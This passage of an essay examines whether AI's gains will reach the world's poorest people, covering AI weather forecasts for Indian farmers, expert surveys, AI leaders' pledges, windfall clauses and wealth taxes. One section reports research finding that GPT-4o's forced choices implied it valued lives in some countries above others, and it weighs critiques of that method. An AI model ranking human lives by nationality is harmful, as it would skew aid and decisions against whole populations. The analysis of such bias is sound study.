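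Dividing 640 people by past performance and by whether they had the adviser leaves only about 160 in each group, so the true effects could differ quite a lot from 15 and 8 per cent. The trial used a model from 2023. Today's systems could study a shop's accounts and follow up each week, which might help weaker owners most because they had trouble choosing and carrying out advice. But all the participants had a business and a phone, so the trial excluded people with neither, who are more likely to be hungry.

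### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Most Indian farmers who depend on rain sow when the monsoon arrives. If they mistake an early shower for the monsoon, they lose money because the seedlings die in the dry spell that follows. In an invented example, a farmer pays 50 coins for seed. A crop sown now sells for 300 if the rain continues, and a crop sown later sells for 200. If she sows now and the rain stops, she loses her seed and has to buy more to sow again. Waiting earns her 150 for certain, while sowing now earns 250 if the rain lasts and 100 if it stops, so she should sow now if the chance of lasting rain is above one in three.

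Without a forecast, she thinks the chance is one in two and sows. If a reliable forecast puts it at one in five, she waits and expects to earn 150 instead of 130. The forecast helps her only because it changes her decision, and only if she can afford to wait.

In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested whether farmers respond to forecasts of when the monsoon will start. They randomly assigned 250 villages in the state of Telangana to receive a forecast, crop insurance, or neither. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. The forecast also changed which crops farmers chose, while the insurance did not.

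In 2025 India's agriculture ministry, with help from the University of Chicago (2025), texted 38 million farmers forecasts of the rains up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European weather centre, with India's rainfall records. To check that the forecasts gave farmers new information, the team used a statistical model of what a farmer would already expect from past years, updated as the season went on without rain. Precision Development (2025), a charity that sends advice to farmers by phone, tested the wording with farmers before the messages went to 13 states.

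The monsoon paused for weeks that summer, as the forecast had predicted. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested AI weather models on years outside their training data and found that the models could predict the start of the rains in each region weeks ahead. The University of Chicago has since begun training meteorologists from Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria to use such models, and planned to add ten more countries in 2026.

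The farmers' gains are less certain than the forecast's accuracy. The University of Chicago cites research in which early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes. That is hard to believe as an average effect of one piece of information, though it could be true of farmers whom a forecast saved from a ruinous choice. The 2025 programme was also a national roll-out, not a randomised trial, so a good or bad year for farmers would not show what effect the messages had. Prices also change when millions of farmers switch crops together. If a whole state switches to cotton, the price may fall, whereas a single village that switches gets the usual price.

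Still, the forecast reached tens of millions of smallholders, which would be surprising if AI served only the rich. It had two advantages over the Kenyan adviser. Each farmer received one fact about her own area instead of a list of ideas to choose from, and a government paid to deliver it to everyone. It helps landless labourers least, because they have nothing to sow and a farmer who plants less land after a bad forecast may hire fewer of them.

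### How language models value lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models value lives in different countries equally. They found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that a life in Pakistan was worth more than one in China, and a life in China more than one in the United States. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

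No model stated such a rate. The researchers inferred it from a long series of forced choices. They described outcomes such as saving a certain number of people in one country from a fatal illness, and asked the model which of two outcomes it preferred. They asked about each pair many times and in both orders, since models tend to favour whichever option comes first. Then they gave every outcome a score, called a utility, chosen so that the differences between scores matched how often the model picked one outcome over the other. For each country $X$ they fitted a curve to the scores:

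$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of people saved, $a_X$ shows how much the model responds to numbers, and $b_X$ is the score for saving one person. The exchange rate is the number of people in one country whose score equals that of one person in another. If two countries have the same $a$, it is

$$\text{exchange rate} = e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

Dividing by $a$ can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose a model picks Japan over the United States 69 per cent of the time when the numbers saved are equal. If the random variation in its choices has a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the two scores is 0.5. One Japanese life is then worth 2.7 American lives if $a$ is 0.5, but 148 if $a$ is 0.1 because the number of people saved barely affects the model's choices. A large exchange rate can therefore result from low sensitivity to the number of lives saved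 rather than a strong preference against Americans.

A forced choice can make a slight habit look like a value, because someone who thinks two lives equally valuable still has to name one. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent values shift with small changes in how researchers ask. When they allowed a neutral answer, they found much less sign that GPT-4o ranked lives by country. The model may also have read more into the forced choice than the researchers who posed it intended. Americans with a treatable illness are more likely to get care anyway, so saving a Pakistani could seem to make more difference.

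*LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), by a blogger who writes as Arctotherium, applied the same method to models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most still valued groups unequally, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast came closest to equality. The first result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model. The new tests don't answer the objections, because they force choices in the same way.

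If a relief agency let such a model set priorities, the model's weak response to the number of people saved could do as much damage as its ranking of countries. On the fitted curve, going from 10 people saved to 100 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a system that followed it would be indifferent between saving 90 more people in a small famine and 9,000 more in a large one. A better test than abstract trades would give models realistic case files that differ only in the family's nationality and ask them to hand out a fixed number of rations.

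### Owners, machines and the hardest people to reach

The language models and the human elites err in different directions. Business students left losers with less than the public would, while GPT-4o's choices mostly favoured people in poorer countries. Hungry people in those countries might therefore do better if machines allocated the food, provided the machines' owners did not change those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its preferences moved towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and a company that can do that can also move them towards its own.

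The experiments on sharing and on AI help are more consistent with each other. If a text message costs a cent, warning 38 million farmers costs $380,000, and the warning can save any one of them a season's seed. Efficiency-minded players give generously when each dollar they give up brings other people many more, as it does here. An elite like the one in these experiments would probably let the poor have forecasts, medical advice and lessons, but it would be slower to pay for food that has to travel a long way to a few people.

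Advice is most useful to people who have something to apply it to, such as a field to farm or stock to trade, and a family that depends on airdrops may have neither.

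## What experts expect and what AI owners have promised

We can judge what might happen outside experiments by asking people who study AI what they expect and by looking at what AI's owners have promised.

### A panel of 272 experts

A Delphi study is a survey that repeats its questions over several rounds. After each round, the panellists see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. Sharing reasons helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, and anonymity prevents panellists from swaying others through fame alone.

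In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished. Each expert rated only the risks they knew well, judging how severe those would be over the next five years. Eighty rated the risk closest to step 2 of the chain, in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it and the benefits are shared unfairly.

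Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The panel's average severity for concentrated power, calculated from these points, was 3.47 out of 5, and the highest for any risk was 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 per cent if companies and governments took no new precautions, and at 11 per cent if they took practical, affordable ones. With those precautions, they also put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11 per cent.

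An 18 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 does not strongly support the claim about hunger. Hunger was not one of the ten kinds of harm on the scale, and the word "catastrophe" covered very different events. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to a global collapse of democracy, among other criteria. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of world output, so an expert who expected AI to ruin a few banks could have given the same answer as one who expected mass starvation.

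The experts may also worry more than most. Some volunteered for the panel, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. About 79 per cent of the panellists who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Two panellists came from Africa, which has more hungry people than any other continent.

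### Forecasts and polls

Economists expect AI to make American wealth more unequal, though not enormously so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave their overall forecasts and their forecasts for a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for the United States. The current and expected 2050 wealth shares come from HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

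| | Now | 2050, expected | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58% | 55% |

The richest tenth of Americans last held 80 per cent of the country's wealth in 1939, when poverty was widespread but there was no famine. According to Morningstar, every expert group in the survey expected AI to concentrate wealth further.

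The forecasts for work are surprisingly mild. Even in a rapid scenario where robots outperform people at nearly every physical task, the typical economist surveyed expected more than half of adults to have a job or want one 20 years later. Some economists pointed out that earlier inventions took decades to spread, and that power plants and factories take years to build. The economists surveyed gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, but AI has advanced so much since the survey closed in February 2026 that this estimate now looks too low.

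The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects a worse outcome. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, quote his prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will make "a few people much richer and most people poorer", though he doesn't say how poor they will become.

The American public is worried too. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wording, and in every one more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited and 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI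 under human control. That is some evidence that voters would support sharing the gains at home, but the question didn't cover workers in other countries, such as Bangladesh.

### Why none of these is a forecast of hunger

People who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may be thinking of other problems, such as fake videos. Forecasts of wealth are more relevant, but estimating the risk of hunger also requires the chance that people would go without food if wealth became highly concentrated. None of these surveys included a question about that. If the chance of extreme concentration were 18 per cent and the chance of mass hunger after it were 1 per cent, the chance of both would be about 0.2 per cent. If the second figure were 30 per cent, the chance of both would be 5.4 per cent.

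Much of the expert debate also leaves out people who have neither property nor a wage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first builder of superhuman AI to dominate everyone else, and another expects humanity to lose control of it. The third expects machines to replace much human work but still assumes that people take part in the economy, if only as owners of capital and consumers, roles that a landless family with no income could not fill.

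A useful survey question would name a measure, a date and a condition. For example, researchers could ask how likely it is that more than 15 per cent of humanity will be undernourished in 2045 if world output per person has at least doubled by then. They could ask specialists in famine and food aid as well as AI experts, and include many more people in Africa and South Asia.

### Musk's prediction and Altman's proposals

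Elon Musk expects AI to lead to a "universal high income", meaning everyone will receive far more than a basic income. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* that he repeated this at the White House on 29 September 2026. Musk said everyone in the world could have better medical care than he does now. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that jobs had always changed.

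This prediction is not a binding commitment. When Musk has said who should pay, he has named the American government. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk recommends "checks issued by the Federal government" as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. Congress would have to approve those cheques and tax somebody to fund them, and they would presumably go to Americans. Musk's remark about medical care included poor countries, but he pledged no money for it, and he had helped to close the US aid agency the year before.

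Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to favour a basic income and now prefers to give people a share of what AI produces. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that in May 2026 Altman called for public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

A slice of computing capacity would be risky to live on, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a slice rents for $5 a day and the price of computing halves every year. If the slice doesn't grow, it brings in about 63 cents a day after three years, and food is unlikely to become cheaper that fast. A share in the companies would protect people better, since its value depends on what the owners earn and not on the price of one product. Altman's proposals don't oblige him or OpenAI to give anyone a slice or a share.

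### OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's founders

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has the firmest of these obligations. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. A charity must by law use its assets for its stated purpose, and the foundation's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court if it doesn't.

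"All of humanity" includes the poorest countries, but the purpose is so broad that the foundation could fulfill it without feeding anyone. It first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. Medical research might eventually save many lives in poor countries, but it won't feed a family that can't buy food. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it has to sell some or wait for dividends before it can spend much.

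The founders of Anthropic have promised a larger part of their wealth. Scott Alexander's essay about moons mentioned Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 10 per cent. Later in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged 80 per cent. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their gifts.

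The 80 per cent pledge binds seven people and, as Amodei described it, had no deadline or list of recipients. Some of the money may well reach poor countries, because several of the founders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has given a lot to global health. The movement also funds research on AI risk, which would compete for the money.

Suppose the seven founders each own 2 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion. Four fifths of their combined wealth would be $112 billion. If they gave it all away in one year, it would cover the $93 billion that the UN estimates ending hunger costs annually, but only for that year. If they put it in a fund that spent 5 per cent a year, it would pay out $5.6 billion annually, slightly more than the $4.6 billion gap that the World Food Programme expects in 2027. The employees' gifts would add to these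 amounts.

### How well billionaires have kept an earlier pledge

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, gives some idea of how such promises turn out. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or at death, according to Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge*. The pledge is a moral commitment, not a contract, and the money can go to any charity, so a gift to a rich university counts as much as food aid for Sudan. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, 194 of them American (Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*). Musk signed in 2012 and Altman in 2024. Still, only 13 per cent of American billionaires have joined, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).

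Most of the signers have become richer. The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors’ Private Foundations* reports that 57 American individuals, couples and families signed the pledge in its first year. Thirty-two of them are still billionaires, and together they are worth $908 billion, 283 per cent more than when they signed. Their fortunes grew by about 9 per cent a year after their gifts, so they would have had to give away roughly another 9 per cent every year to keep their wealth from growing.

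The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, calls the pledge mostly unfulfilled (Fortune (2025)). John and Laura Arnold are the only living American couple from the original group to have given away half of their wealth. They have donated about $4.76 billion and have about $2.92 billion left, according to The Wealth Advisor. Of the 22 signers who have died, only Chuck Feeney gave away his whole fortune while alive.

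"Unfulfilled" is a little harsh, because the pledge allows people to wait until they die. The 283 per cent figure also leaves out signers who are no longer billionaires, some of whom may have given a lot away. But the record shows that people who sincerely intend to give can keep putting it off while their wealth grows, and by then the money may come too late for people who are hungry.

Almost 80 per cent of the original signers' gifts went to their own foundations, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. That money can still help the poor. In 2025 Gates said he would give away nearly all his wealth through the Gates Foundation by 2045, and the foundation spends heavily on health and farming in poor countries. But other foundations can spend slowly, since American law requires them to pay out only about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Trammell and Patel expect returns far above that in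 a fully automated economy. A foundation that started with $10 billion, earned 15 per cent a year and then spent 5 per cent would have about $59 billion after 20 years. Its yearly spending would have grown as well, but the increase would help only people who had survived until then.

### A windfall clause

Some researchers have tried to design promises that a court could enforce. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes the best-known one, a contract in which an AI company agrees now to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Signing would cost little today because such profits are unlikely, and it would earn the company some goodwill. The table applies an example schedule from the paper to world output of $123.6 trillion.

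| Yearly profit as a share of world output | The same in dollars | Share of profit in this band that the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $124 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $124 billion to $1.24 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.24 trillion to $12.4 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.4 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would owe about $164 billion, well above the UN's estimate of the cost of ending hunger. The money is meant for all of humanity, so unlike most other proposals, this one would include poor countries from the start.

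The main objection is that a company rich enough to owe the money might also have the power to avoid paying it. It could move its profits to a firm that never signed the contract, or press a government to cancel it. It could also reduce the amount owed by splitting up. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of world output would together owe about $99 billion, while a single company with the same total profit would owe about $2 trillion.

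No large AI company is known to have signed such a clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's 2019 rule limiting its first investors to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that to go to its charity. A reorganisation in October 2025 replaced the limit with ordinary shares. In exchange, the charity got its 26 per cent stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The charity can therefore expect money sooner, but outside investors may keep much more of a very large profit.

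### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them a dividend, as Alaska's does with oil money. The hard part is getting the shares. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), an essay quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares. These shares would go to every American adult, along with the proceeds of a tax on land. If nobody sold their shares, the public would own about 40 per cent of the companies after 20 years.

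But people short of money would sell their shares, and their families could go hungry later. Milanovic's version avoids this by forbidding resale. A fund that keeps the shares and pays out only the dividends would also avoid it, but politicians could cut the payment, as Alaska's governor did, or spend the fund on something else. A government that owns much of an AI company may also be reluctant to regulate it.

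The United States took two small steps in 2025. The government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, though any profit goes to the Treasury, not directly to citizens. Congress also created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If that money grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. At the same rate, it would then yield $120 a year, enough for about 40 days of a healthy diet at today's North American prices. Giving every child some capital is the right principle for a world without wages, but the amount would have to be about nine times larger just to cover food.

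Each national wealth fund belongs to one country. A Malawian fund could buy shares in American AI companies, but Malawi would first have to raise the money.

### Basic income

Amodei has been more specific than Musk about who would pay for a basic income. Knight quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains could finance it if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. His own company would presumably pay some of these taxes. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a wealth tax and a basic income would be necessary if AI replaced most workers.

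Economists' usual objection to a basic income is that people would work less. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to lower the share of adults in the workforce by 2 percentage points. About 37 per cent of them supported a basic income, compared with 48 per cent of the public. Only 14 per cent of the economists supported guaranteeing everyone a job, while 57 per cent of the public did.

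The economists' forecast matches the results of a large trial that Altman helped to fund. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 Americans on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with people who got $50 a month, they were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. The lost work is a real objection to such payments while the economy needs workers. Under full automation, the objection would mostly disappear because nobody would need those hours.

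In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, began paying its resident citizens about $200 every three months, or $2.19 a day. That would help with food but not cover a family's other needs. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to finance, a rare case of a rich country paying towards another country's basic income. But the United States tested nuclear weapons on the islands and still has a military base there, and most poor countries have no such claim on a rich one.

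### A global tax on capital

If nearly all income went to the owners of capital, as it eventually does in several of the economic models, governments would have to tax capital to pay for almost anything. Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax that rises with wealth. They accept that it would slow growth, because an economy run by machines grows by reinvesting and the tax would leave less to reinvest. Heavier taxes on large inheritances might do less damage, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend.

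A bigger problem is that owners can invest somewhere else. If an investor has equal capital in two countries and one raises its tax, she could leave her existing factories where they are but put all her new money into the other country. She would have twice as much capital there after around a decade with returns of 5 per cent a year, or after a year with returns of 100 per cent. Robot factories also don't need to be near skilled workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters.

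Countries can threaten tax havens today because the havens are small. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland to weaken its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. In an automated world, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries threatening it.

Trammell and Patel also consider taxing land and other natural resources, which owners can't move abroad. They reject this as a way to limit inequality because it could raise at most about 5 per cent of world income, which is all that resources earn. But it looks much better as a way to prevent hunger. In an economy ten times as large as today's, a healthy diet for everyone alive would cost 0.64 per cent of output, so a tax that took about an eighth of resource income would pay for it. Even at today's size, taking less than half of resource income would cover the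 2.69 billion people who can't afford that diet. A tax on capital could also be very low if it only had to pay for food, which would give owners less reason to leave.

Recent attempts to tax the very rich or coordinate taxes between countries have mostly been defeated or weakened. In February 2025 the lower house of the French parliament approved a minimum yearly tax of 2 per cent on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it in June. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of a 15 per cent minimum tax on company profits, after pressure from the Trump administration.

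Even if a tax of this kind succeeded, each government would keep the revenue it collected. Trammell and Patel call the hope of redistributing money between countries "even more utopian" than the hope of coordinating the tax. People in countries with little capital to tax would depend most on this redistribution.
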